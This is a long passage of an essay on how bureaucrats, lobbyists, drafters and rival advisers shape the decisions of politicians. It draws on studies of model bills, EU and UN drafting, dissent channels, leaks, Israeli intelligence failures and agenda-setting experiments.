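Other studies find that elected politicians change what agencies do quite quickly. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, used records of activities such as inspections and enforcement to track seven American federal agencies through the late 1970s and early 1980s. All seven responded to political intervention. Presidents' appointments of new agency heads had the most effect, and changes in budgets and signals from Congress also mattered. Ronald Reagan took office during this period with a clear wish to cut regulation, so political control was probably at its strongest. Together with Weingast and Moran's findings on the Federal Trade Commission, the study is good evidence against the view that agencies simply run themselves.

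The two groups of studies may disagree largely because they measure different things. A president can see how many inspections an agency carries out and can replace its head if the number is wrong. Hardly any president has a view on how much of one chemical a type of factory may emit, and the agency hears about that mostly from the factory's owners. On this reading, politicians keep control of the direction and intensity of policy where they care about it, while officials and industry have more influence over technical content. No study here tests this directly by following the same decision at both levels.

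Politicians also need a reason to use the control they have. *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2016) describes another Ugandan experiment, which gave the voters of randomly chosen politicians a scorecard of how those politicians had performed. These politicians did better afterwards, including at securing development projects, but only in constituencies where they faced serious competition for their seats.

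## First drafts of statutes and treaties

Whoever writes the first draft of a rule, bill or treaty chooses which questions it answers, and the draft's wording stands wherever nobody objects. Businesses that comment on a published rule are reacting to a text that officials have already spent months writing. Legislators who amend a bill and diplomats who join a negotiation after a draft has circulated are also reacting to a text that already exists.

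### Why a first draft survives

People tend to adjust too little from a starting point, even an arbitrary one, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. For *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. A draft bill that gives factories 90 days to report a spill may have a similar effect, with legislators debating whether to shorten the deadline to 60 days but not considering two.

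Rewriting also takes effort. Suppose rewording a clause of a bill bothers a minister as much as leaving it 5 points away from what she wants. If officials draft one clause 80 points off, she rewrites it. If they draft 20 clauses that are each 4 points off, the total is still 80, but she leaves them all alone because rewording them would bother her more than accepting them. In a negotiation, each change also needs other people's consent, and a delegate who reopens one clause invites everyone else to reopen the clauses on which they gave way. The draft then works much like a status quo point, even if it has no legal force.

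Legislators mostly amend what a bill already contains. A legislator who dislikes a 90-day period in the bill can strike it out, but one who wants a right of appeal must first notice that the bill has none. Procedure can make omissions harder to fix. In Britain, members of parliament go through a bill clause by clause and usually consider proposed new clauses last. They cannot propose anything outside the bill's scope, which depends on what the drafters put in it.

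A draft can also survive unchanged because it was good, or because the drafter had already included what readers would have demanded. Unchanged wording is therefore as ambiguous a sign of the drafter's power as an accepted recommendation is of an adviser's.

### Who writes the text of American laws

Members of Congress write very little of the text they vote on. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff responsible for drafting, from both parties and both chambers, who said that members contribute only in general terms. Policy staff set out the ideas, sometimes as bullet points, and nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel usually turn them into statutory language. In some committees, including the Senate's finance committee, members vote on a plain-language description of the bill, not its text.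 One respondent said that even "the very best members" read only summaries.

Congress's offices of legislative counsel draft most federal legislation, according to Cross and Gluck (2020). The Senate office describes itself as strictly nonpartisan and says it does not make policy. The staff whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed said that the policy staff were the subject experts, so the lawyers who write a bill often know less about its subject than the staff who request it. Staff also insisted that they would lose their jobs if they worked against their members' wishes. That is probably true of open defiance, but a member who reads only summaries would be slow to notice a small departure from those wishes.

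Shobe (2014) takes a more favourable view. He argues that Congress once lacked the means to draft laws well, but over about forty years it acquired professional researchers, nonpartisan drafters and hundreds of specialised committee staff, who now produce carefully researched and clearly written statutes. He also counts "countless lobbyists" among those overseeing the process.

Advisers can change the wording of a bill without drafting any of it. In the second part of their study, Bressman and Gluck describe how drafters rewrite bills to suit the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what legislation will cost. One drafter said that in tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score", and that staff start from a target figure and send in draft after draft until the estimate fits. Another avoided catch-all phrases at the end of lists because they raised the estimate.

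### Model bills

Many state legislatures are part-time and have few staff, which gives outsiders a chance to draft their bills. Conservative activists founded the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) in 1973 to bring state legislators together with private companies. Its members write "model bills" that legislators can take home and introduce. Companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators paid $50. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would bring ideas back from the meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and declare them his own.

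*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) combines a 1995 survey of state legislators with an internal scorecard from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which listed 231 state enactments based on its model bills that year. Hertel-Fernandez estimates that a state would enact 14 ALEC bills if its legislators spent the least time on policy work, and about two if they spent the most. Among individual legislators in ten states, those who led no committees, and so had less staff help, took about 17 per cent of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7 per cent for those with three or more leadership posts. An Oregon legislator who called ALEC "a great resource" had only two part-time staff, his wife and an aide.

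Hertel-Fernandez accepts that his figures can't show what the same legislators would have done with more help. He also had only one year of scorecard data.

Text matching starts from the laws themselves, whereas a scorecard records what the organisation chose to claim. A program typically cuts each document into short runs of consecutive words, finds the runs that two documents share and measures how much of one document recurs in the other. Researchers must discount stock legal phrases and decide how much overlap counts as copying. If they have the original model bill, they can compare every other bill with it. They could do the same with an AI system's draft if someone had kept it. Without the original, they can still compare bills with one another. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a tool from the Center for Public Integrity, a journalism organisation,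 that searches for wording from one state's bill in other states' bills. A match between two bills suggests a common source but doesn't identify it.

Comparing a law with the bill that bears its number can be misleading. The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, began as a House bill about tax credits for homebuyers in the armed forces, and the Senate replaced the whole text. A program comparing the law with the House bill would find almost nothing left of the original, but the replacement had its own first draft, which Senate leaders had assembled from two committees' bills.

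*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobby with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013, looking for shared ideas as well as shared wording. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a broader search, which compared nearly a million bills with model bills from many companies, industry groups and think tanks. It counted only bills that copied a model almost entirely.

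| Count | Period | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own claim | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| *Capturing Business Power* | 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| The 2019 investigation | Eight years | At least 10,000 | More than 2,100 | About 21% |

The bills in the second row made up about 0.8 per cent of all bills introduced and 0.7 per cent of all bills enacted, so bills that drew on the lobby's proposals were no more likely to pass than others. A ready-made draft apparently helped the lobby get bills introduced but did not help it get them passed.

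ALEC's scorecard for 1995 lists 231 enactments, nearly three times the yearly average of 83 found by text matching. ALEC may have overcounted, but Hertel-Fernandez checked its claims in ten states and matched nearly all of them to real laws. The group may have had an unusually successful year in 1995, or legislators may have disguised some of the wording well enough that the software missed it.

Legislators who copy a lobby's text may already have agreed with it, and Hertel-Fernandez's figures suggest that ALEC mostly saved work for such legislators. The most conservative legislators took 35 per cent of their bills from ALEC if they held no leadership posts and 10 per cent if they held three or more. Among the most liberal, leadership posts made no detectable difference. Even so, a legislator who favours twenty reforms and has time for three may choose the three for which a lobby has already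 written bills, which gives the lobby control over its allies' agenda.

Some legislators did sponsor bills they might have rejected if they had known more. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired a caucus of progressive legislators in Virginia, said that colleagues had introduced ALEC bills after being told only that they were pro-business, without hearing how the bills might affect workers. Other copied bills were harmless or useful. The Daily Beast's *At Least 10,000 Bills Copy Language Pushed by Corporations* mentions one that toughened the penalties for human trafficking and one that made it easier for members of the armed forces to vote.

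### A bank's paragraphs in a swaps bill

In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let banks keep more of their trade in swaps, a type of financial contract, in federally backed units. The bill amended the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which had sought to move that trade out of those units. Reporters from the New York Times and Mother Jones obtained draft wording that lobbyists for Citigroup, one of America's largest banks, had offered to legislators. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations. Project Syndicate's *Why Let a Bank Write U.S. Financial Reform Legislation* reports that legislators copied two important paragraphs almost exactly, changing two words to make them plural.

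This is stronger evidence of influence than most text matches, because the reporters had the lobbyists' draft and the Treasury had objected to the bill. But it doesn't show that the draft won the votes. Seventy Democrats supported the bill and 119 opposed it, and MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) reports that the supporters had received on average 2.5 times as much money from banks as the opponents. The donations may have persuaded the supporters, or banks may have given to politicians who already agreed with them. The Senate never voted on the bill, but Congress put much the same provision into a large spending law in December 2014, when rejecting the provision would have meant reopening the whole budget.

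### The Commission's right to propose

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose most EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can ask for a proposal but can't introduce one themselves. For most of the procedure, the Council needs all 27 governments to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes, but only 15, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, to accept it. The unanimity rule lapses in the final stage, and the Commission often accepts changes before then because it wants the law to pass. Negotiators for the three institutions work from a four-column table containing the Commission's text, Parliament's amendments, the Council's amendments and the agreed wording, in that order.

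The European Parliament and the Council change a great deal in the Commission's drafts. Members of the Parliament's lead committee proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to the Commission's 2012 draft of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, Parliament asked for 5, and the final law set the maximum at 4. But the law kept the Commission's basic design, a single regulation that applies directly in every member state.

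Legislators can also fill a gap if something outside the text draws attention to it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Council and Parliament added such rules during negotiations, after ChatGPT had made the omission obvious.

A legislature can reject a draft outright. In July 2005 the European Parliament rejected a directive on patents for computer-related inventions by 648 votes to 14, after three years of work and a campaign by software developers. Members who wanted stronger patents joined those who wanted weaker ones, because each side feared the other's amendments. The Commission made no new proposal, so the existing patent rules stayed in place. The Commission couldn't force the law through, but because only it could propose legislation, no one else could introduce a replacement.

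### Trade agreements copied from trade agreements

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2016. President Obama defended it as a way for the United States, rather than China, to write the rules of trade. In *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?*, Allee and Lugg (2016) compared its text with 74 earlier agreements that its members had signed. They found that the ten closest matches were all agreements the United States had signed, and that the most controversial chapters also drew heavily on American wording.

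Negotiators widely reuse text from earlier trade agreements, according to a study of several hundred agreements by the political scientists Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig (2019), summarised in PoliSciData's *Contrary Wisdom*. At least a hundred of the agreements took 80 per cent or more of their wording from a single earlier one. Negotiators have good reasons for this, since officials and courts already know what the old wording means. Six of the other eleven TPP countries had previously signed trade agreements with the United States, so much of the American text was already law in those countries.

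The United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017, which provided a rough test of what the other governments had wanted. They kept most of the agreement but suspended 22 provisions, many of them on intellectual property, that the United States had pushed for. Those provisions are the clearest evidence of American influence, because the other governments suspended them once the United States was no longer there to insist. It is less clear why they kept the rest. They may have liked it, or they may have feared that reopening one chapter would reopen them all.

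### Penholders and single texts

On most subjects before the UN Security Council, one member, called the penholder, writes the first draft of each resolution and leads the negotiation over it. Britain, France and the United States hold most of these roles, under an informal practice that took shape around 2010. The penholder often settles a text with the other permanent members before the ten elected members see it, sometimes only days before a peacekeeping mission's mandate expires. An elected member that objects then risks being blamed for letting the mission lapse.

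Any member of the UN Security Council may lead the drafting of resolutions on an issue, and elected members sometimes do. In 2014 Australia, Jordan and Luxembourg drafted the resolutions on humanitarian aid to Syria. Leading the drafting does not guarantee the outcome, because any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and a peacekeeping mission depends in practice on the consent of the host country. France led the drafting on Mali until Mali's military government objected to this role in 2023 and then demanded that the UN mission leave, and France drafted the resolution that closed the mission.

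A mediator can use a draft to get around a deadlock. At Camp David in September 1978, President Carter's team wrote a single text for Egypt and Israel, asked each side what was wrong with it and rewrote it in response. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who popularised the method in *Getting to Yes* (1981), count about 23 drafts in thirteen days. Neither President Sadat nor Prime Minister Begin had to offer a concession during the drafting. At the end each faced a yes-or-no choice on the whole text, much like Romer and Rosenthal's voter, except that the two leaders' objections had already shaped it. The Palestinians were not there to object. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, but the plan for Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza was never carried out.

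The UN's Law of the Sea conference, which began in 1973, involved about 150 countries and had no agreed draft. In 1975 its president asked the chairs of the three main committees each to write a single text as a basis for negotiation. Delegates could then argue about one set of articles instead of dozens of rival proposals, but the chairs gained considerable power. In 1977 the chair of the committee on deep-sea mining, Paul Engo of Cameroon, issued a version that departed from the compromise delegates had been discussing, and the American delegation denounced it. The following year the conference decided that no chair could revise the text on his own initiative. Changes had to come out of the negotiations or have widespread support in the full conference.

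The conference adopted the convention in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it because of its mining rules, and most industrial countries did not join. In 1994, before the convention took effect, governments adopted a further agreement that set aside several of those rules, including limits on production and a duty on mining companies to share their technology. The industrial countries had lost the argument over the text, but the mining system couldn't work without their money and companies.

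## Dissent, leaks and factions in human governments

The American delegation could denounce Paul Engo's text on deep-sea mining in 1977 because it had its own lawyers and mining specialists. A minister who hears from only one group of officials can't challenge their advice in this way. If another adviser knows the same facts and wants something different, the minister may learn what the officials left out. The officials also have reason to leave out less, because the other adviser might tell the minister.

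### Why a rival helps

Suppose a water department wants a minister to build several reservoirs. It has a survey of each one, scoring it from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The minister is trusting and assumes a score of 50 for any survey she isn't shown. The department therefore hides every score below 50, and she overrates those projects by 25 points on average. Now suppose the Treasury also has the surveys and wants to spend nothing. It shows her every score below 50, while the department shows her the rest, so she learns every true score without having to ask why a survey was withheld. If the Treasury gets only half the surveys, it still corrects half of her mistakes.

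Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between rival advisers can make up for a decision-maker who knows little and doesn't think strategically, if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance their welfare. Otherwise she must also be sceptical of what they tell her. Rivalry can also bring out facts she would never think to ask about, because a rival who knows them can raise them. But if two rival departments both approved a dam that turns out to be unsafe, neither gains by telling her.

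Advisers also need a reason to look for evidence. Suppose one official can search for evidence both for and against the reservoir, each search has an even chance of success, and the minister can reward him only when his findings settle the matter. Searching on one side earns the reward half the time. Searching on both sides also earns it half the time, because he otherwise finds either nothing or evidence on both sides, which cancels out. He therefore has no reason to do the second search, and if he does it and finds evidence on both sides, he may hide one side to get the reward. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows that someone in the minister's position can do better with two partisans, each rewarded if the decision goes his or her way. In the example, if one advocate searches, searching raises the other's chance of winning from zero to a quarter.

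Often nobody can prove a claim, as with the officials' figure for the flood wall. Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. She never gains from asking both if both want more spending than she does, but she always gains if one wants more and the other less. Even then, she can't learn the whole truth if each expert speaks only once, though she may learn it from a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

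Rivals can also make a deal. The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses how a supervisor who is meant to report on a subordinate may agree to stay quiet. Suppose a Treasury auditor can prove that a repair needs £60,000, not the £100,000 the department has requested. If he says nothing, the department keeps the extra £40,000 and can spend up to that much on favours for him, such as a good job later. If those favours are worth half as much to him as they cost the department, the minister must offer him at least £20,000 to speak, which halves her saving. If they are worth their full cost to him, she saves nothing.

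### Rivals by design

Franklin Roosevelt, American president from 1933 to 1945, deliberately gave his officials overlapping jobs. Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins ran separate public works agencies that competed for the same money, so each had good reason to tell the president about the other's failings. The historian Arthur Schlesinger argued in *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958) that Roosevelt wanted such quarrels because they brought decisions up to him. The political scientist Richard Neustadt reported in *Presidential Power* (1960) that an aide would spend days digging out a fact, only to find that the president already knew it and more. The feuds took up officials' time, and the method needed a president patient enough to referee them. Most of the evidence for the method's success comes from people who admired Roosevelt.

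The political scientist Alexander George tried to turn such rivalry into a procedure, which he called "multiple advocacy" in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). The president makes sure that every interesting option has an advocate and makes up for any advocate's lack of staff, information or influence. Someone also watches for nine common malfunctions. In one, advisers settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation. In another, only a plan's own backers test its assumptions, as happened before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

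George gave the job of watching to the president's national security assistant, who was not to advise on policy, defend it in public or carry it out. An assistant with a favourite option might otherwise limit its critics' time with the president, just as a special adviser can hold back a submission. It proved hard to keep the role neutral. The political scientist Moens described how Jimmy Carter's assistant, Zbigniew Brzezinski, went from broker to advocate on arms control, the Ogaden war, relations with China and the fall of the Shah of Iran.

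Rival departments may also leave each other alone. By 1969 hardly anyone in the American government wanted biological weapons except the army, and within it mainly the branch that specialised in them. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cites an account that the question had never reached the president because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage from recommending a change. Richard Nixon renounced the weapons that year, after his staff ordered a study of the options.

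In *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (1972), George claimed the American decisions on Indochina in 1954 and on the Cuban missiles in 1962 as successes for multiple advocacy. He and Eric Stern reviewed the evidence in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that the practices had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for a clear test. George was judging his own proposal in both works.

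### The Dissent Channel

In 1970 a State Department task force said the department's lack of a system for challenging its policies was a major weakness. The next year the department created the Dissent Channel, which lets a diplomat send a disagreement to the secretary's policy planning staff without a superior's approval. The staff must answer, and the rules forbid reprisals. Like the Kangxi emperor's palace memorials, the channel bypasses the people who normally decide what the principal reads.

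In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, in what was then East Pakistan, sent a famous early dissent cable. He and his colleagues protested against Washington's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians. Nixon and his assistant Henry Kissinger were secretly arranging an opening to China through Pakistan's president. They kept their policy and had Blood recalled. The cable informed them, but their goals differed from those of its signatories.

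Later messages also failed to change policy directly. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes on the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. In 2017, about a thousand officials signed a protest against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary replied that they could "get with the program" or leave. In July 2021, 23 officials at the Kabul embassy warned that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The Taliban took the city a month later. The State Department said that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had read the cable and replied.

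These are the messages that leaked or caused a dispute, so they probably make the channel look less effective than it is. Outsiders might never hear of a message that quietly persuaded a secretary, and they can't count the times officials dropped a weak argument because a colleague might write a dissent.

### Leaks

An official who can't persuade anyone inside the government can go to the press. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on a secret 7,000-page history of American policy in Vietnam, gave most of it to the *New York Times*, which began publishing it in June 1971. The history, known as the Pentagon Papers, showed Congress and the voters that successive governments had been much gloomier about the war in private than in public. The Supreme Court refused to stop publication, and in 1973 a judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg because of government misconduct, including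 a burglary at his psychiatrist's office.

American governments condemn leaks constantly but rarely prosecute them. They brought roughly a dozen cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under Obama (Pozen, 2013, *The Leaky Leviathan*). Even among leaks that agencies had reported to the Justice Department or officials had publicly documented, fewer than three in a thousand led to charges.

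The usual explanation for why few leakers are prosecuted is that they are hard to catch and that a trial might reveal more secrets. Pozen argued that senior officials also benefit from leaks. They "plant" some stories themselves, and many others are partly authorised leaks, which he called "pleaks". If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would know that any unpunished story came from senior officials, and would discount it. Tolerating some unauthorised leaks therefore keeps planted stories credible. As evidence, Pozen pointed out that agencies report only a small fraction of leaks, and that the Justice Department rarely uses its power to demand journalists' records.

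Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubted that officials choose to leave most leakers unprosecuted. Real leaks don't hide planted ones very well, because informed readers can often guess the source of a story by asking whom it helps, as many did when details of the American drone programme appeared. If prosecutors regularly went after journalists' records, leakers could turn to publishers abroad, as Edward Snowden did with his files on American surveillance. The press and campaign groups also make enforcement politically unpleasant. A low rate of prosecution could therefore reflect either deliberate tolerance or these obstacles to enforcement. The rate can also rise, and the American Constitution Society (ACS, 2017) warned that the first Trump administration meant to pursue leakers aggressively.

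A legislature or public that depends on leaks sees what the leakers choose to disclose. Pozen cites a survey of senior officials whose most common reasons for leaking were to correct false information, to draw attention to an issue or option, and to win support outside government. Agencies also leak to weaken one another. When a minister reads in the newspaper that her slurry rules will ruin farmers, she learns something, but the leak may have come from a faction that wanted another option.

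### Israel in 1973 and 2023

In 1973 the Israeli cabinet relied solely on military intelligence, known as Aman, to tell it whether war was likely. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran agents but had no research department to write a rival estimate, and the Foreign Ministry's researchers were few and weak. Aman's analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The belief rested partly on good Egyptian documents, but President Sadat had decided in late 1972 to go to war without waiting for those weapons.

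That spring the Israeli army had prepared for an attack that Aman thought unlikely. None came, which raised Aman's standing with ministers. In the autumn Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal for what it called an exercise, while Syria built up its forces in the north. In early October Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the southern command, wrote papers warning that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass them on to Aman's headquarters. On 5 October, as Soviet families hurriedly left Egypt and Syria, Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, still told ministers that war was unlikely.

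Zeira also controlled special devices for listening to Egyptian communications. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argued in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that Zeira had kept them switched off for most of the crisis, while the chief of staff, David Elazar, believed they were working and was reassured that they had picked up nothing. Zeira has defended his conduct.

Early on 6 October 1973 the head of the Mossad reported from London that an Egyptian source had told him war would begin that day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, before most Israeli reserves had reached their units. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

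The commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, president of the Supreme Court, recommended removing Zeira and Elazar. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, partly because he had acted on his experts' advice. It also recommended ending the monopoly by creating a research unit in the Mossad, strengthening the one in the Foreign Ministry and appointing an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Israel built up both research units, but the adviser's post did not last, and Aman remained the main source of national estimates. Aman also set up a small review department to argue against Aman's own assessments. Israelis call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

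Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. In November the *New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Israeli journalists have also reported that the head of the review department questioned the prevailing view of Hamas in the weeks before the attack.

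Aman no longer had a monopoly. The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, ran its own agents in Gaza and reported to the prime minister, not the army. The night before the attack, both services saw worrying signs, including Israeli SIM cards coming into use in Gaza. Their leaders consulted one another and concluded that a major attack was not imminent. Both believed that Hamas was deterred and mainly wanted to govern Gaza, and the government had built its policy on the same belief.

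Correlated errors are mistakes that several advisers make together, so that their agreement proves little. If three services each miss one attack in ten for unrelated reasons, all three miss the same attack one time in a thousand. If they miss attacks because they share a belief, all three miss one in ten. The reforms after 1973 gave ministers more estimators but couldn't make those estimators think differently from one another. But both cases are famous failures, so they can't show how often rival assessments have prevented a failure.

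### Appointed dissenters

Assigning someone to disagree seems an easy way to break up a shared belief, and it helps in some experiments. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined earlier studies and found that groups given a devil's advocate's critique generally made better decisions than groups given only an expert's recommendation.

Real dissent may work better than assigned dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared small groups in which one member held a minority view with groups in which one member was asked to argue for it. The groups with a real dissenter produced more original thoughts and better solutions than those with any of the three versions of the assigned role that the study tested. People may argue harder for a view they hold, and listeners may find it easier to ignore someone who was told to disagree. However, the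 participants had little at stake, and the study measured ideas rather than the outcomes of government decisions.

A principal can also treat a sincere dissenter as if he were only playing a role. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalation in Vietnam in the 1960s, and President Johnson regularly let him say so. James Thomson, who had worked in the administration, described in a 1968 article how such dissenters became "domesticated". The escalation continued, but Ball could feel that he had spoken up, and the other officials could feel that they had listened.

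### When the rival misleads

Outside critics can be as biased as the advisers they check. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. The best-known panel, Team B, studied Soviet aims under the historian Richard Pipes, and its members already thought the CIA was too complacent. They concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. When they found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, they suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one undetected. They also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235.

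Team B's conclusions reached the press that December, shortly before Carter took office, and strengthened opponents of arms control. Pipes maintained that the panel had rightly criticised the CIA for assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans. But nobody appointed a panel to argue that the agency was too pessimistic, although a 1989 CIA review found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation. A president who read both papers would have seen an estimate that was too high and a challenge to it that went even higher. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, he would have consulted two experts with the same bias.

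### What dissenters need

The dissenters in these cases relied on separate careers, consciences, friendships, loyalties outside government and access to the press. A Treasury official can criticise the water department's reservoir because the water department doesn't decide who gets promoted at the Treasury. Siman-Tov had no such protection, because his paper had to pass through the officer he reported to. Copies of one AI system would not have separate careers either.

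Ellsberg followed his conscience in leaking the Pentagon Papers and faced charges carrying up to 115 years in prison. Most officials who disagree with a policy don't leak documents, and many resign quietly or stay and say nothing. Loyalties outside government make smaller acts of dissent easier. An engineer may refuse to sign a false safety report for fear of losing other engineers' respect, and an official who belongs to a party or a church can consult people who don't work for the minister.

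Friendships can help or hinder the flow of information to leaders. Roosevelt learned a good deal from friends outside the official hierarchy and from his wife Eleanor, who travelled the country and told him what she had seen. But a Treasury auditor who has lunch every week with the head of the water department may be slower to report an inflated request, even if neither of them ever mentions a favour.

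Ellsberg had tried Congress before he went to the press. He gave much of the study to Senator William Fulbright, a leading critic of the war, who asked the Pentagon to release it and did not publish it when the Pentagon refused. The study became public only after Ellsberg found a newspaper willing to risk prosecution.

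## Laboratory experiments on agenda setters and selective disclosure

In a laboratory experiment, researchers set what each volunteer wants, for example by paying her $8 if her committee picks one option and $2 if it picks another. They can then work out what the committee would choose by itself, add an adviser and measure how far the result moves. A historian can only infer what an adviser such as Eli Zeira wanted, or what ministers would have decided without him.

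### A flying club's new aircraft

In the 1970s the law professor Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club whose members disagreed strongly about which new fleet to choose. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that discussion had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and that the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda, and they wrote a sequence of questions designed to lead to the fleet they wanted. The club chose that fleet, according to *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (Levine and Plott, 1977).

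An agenda of this kind sorts the options into groups and asks members to choose between the groups. Suppose the club has 11 members and three possible fleets:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Small planes only | Mixed | Large planes only |
| 4 | Large planes only | Mixed | Small planes only |
| 3 | Mixed | Small planes only | Large planes only |

Seven of the 11 members prefer the mixed fleet to small planes only, and seven prefer it to large planes only, so it would win any series of head-to-head votes. Someone who wants only small planes can still get them by first asking whether the club should buy one type of plane or a mixture. If members vote for the group that contains their favourite, one type wins by eight votes to three. Small planes then beat large ones by seven to four. If the first question had been whether to buy any large planes,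 the club would have chosen the mixed fleet.

The agenda fails if the four members who want large planes look ahead, see that they will lose the second vote and choose the mixture at the start. In Plott and Levine's model, some voters pick the group with their favourite option, some avoid the group with the option they like least, and others compare the groups' average value. In the example, members who avoided their least favourite would all vote for the mixture. So the person who writes the agenda needs to know how members vote as well as what they want.

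One meeting can't show what the club would have bought under another agenda, so Plott and Levine ran laboratory experiments in which they paid committee members according to the option the group chose. They concluded that someone who controls only the agenda can control the decision "within a range of circumstances", but they didn't know how wide the range was. According to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the result clearly held when the rules severely restricted conversation among members. This condition matters because a show of hands before the first vote would have told the supporters of large planes how the voting would go, and cabinet ministers can usually talk to one another before a meeting.

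### Committees that bargain

In Niskanen's model, a bureau that alone can make proposals gets its favourite of the options the legislature prefers to the status quo. Eavey and Miller (1983) tested this on voting committees in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*. They found that sole control of proposals gave the agenda setter a bargaining position, but not the power to impose a favourite option on the committee.

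A likely reason is that people refuse offers they think unfair. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to share a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept a penny, but people often refuse offers of less than a fifth of the sum, and proposers typically offer around 40 per cent. A school board that could in theory get 160 from a voter who wants 100 may ask for 130, because she might turn down 160 out of resentment.

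Most advisers know more than the people they advise and also have some control over the options. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, separated these two advantages by varying how much an outsider knew and how far the outsider controlled the agenda of the same kind of committee. A monopoly on either information or the agenda was enough to move the committee away from the option that a majority would otherwise have chosen. An outsider with both did not necessarily do better than an outsider with one. Altfeld and Miller's interpretation, which fits the results, is that an expert has to win the committee's trust while an agenda setter has to bargain against it, so the same person finds it hard to do both. If they are right, officials who give a minister a single option and a deadline may also lead her to doubt their figures.

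Niskanen's remedy for overspending was competition between bureaus. Eavey's *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (1987) found, in experiments with three-person committees, that merely giving a second bureau the same functions was not enough, and questioned the assumption that bureaus will compete whenever they can. Giving each setter a different subject has a weakness too. In Eavey and Miller's *Subcommittee Agenda Control* (1995), several setters each controlled proposals in a different field. One standard theory predicts that each will act alone, but they made deals across fields. A minister who gives housing and transport to different teams may therefore get two proposals that reflect a deal the teams have already made.

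### How much truth biased advisers tell

In cheap-talk theory, a biased adviser can convey only rough information. Cai and Wang (2006) tested this in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. They showed one participant, the sender, the number 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender reported a number, truthfully or not, to a receiver, who then chose an action. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a higher action.

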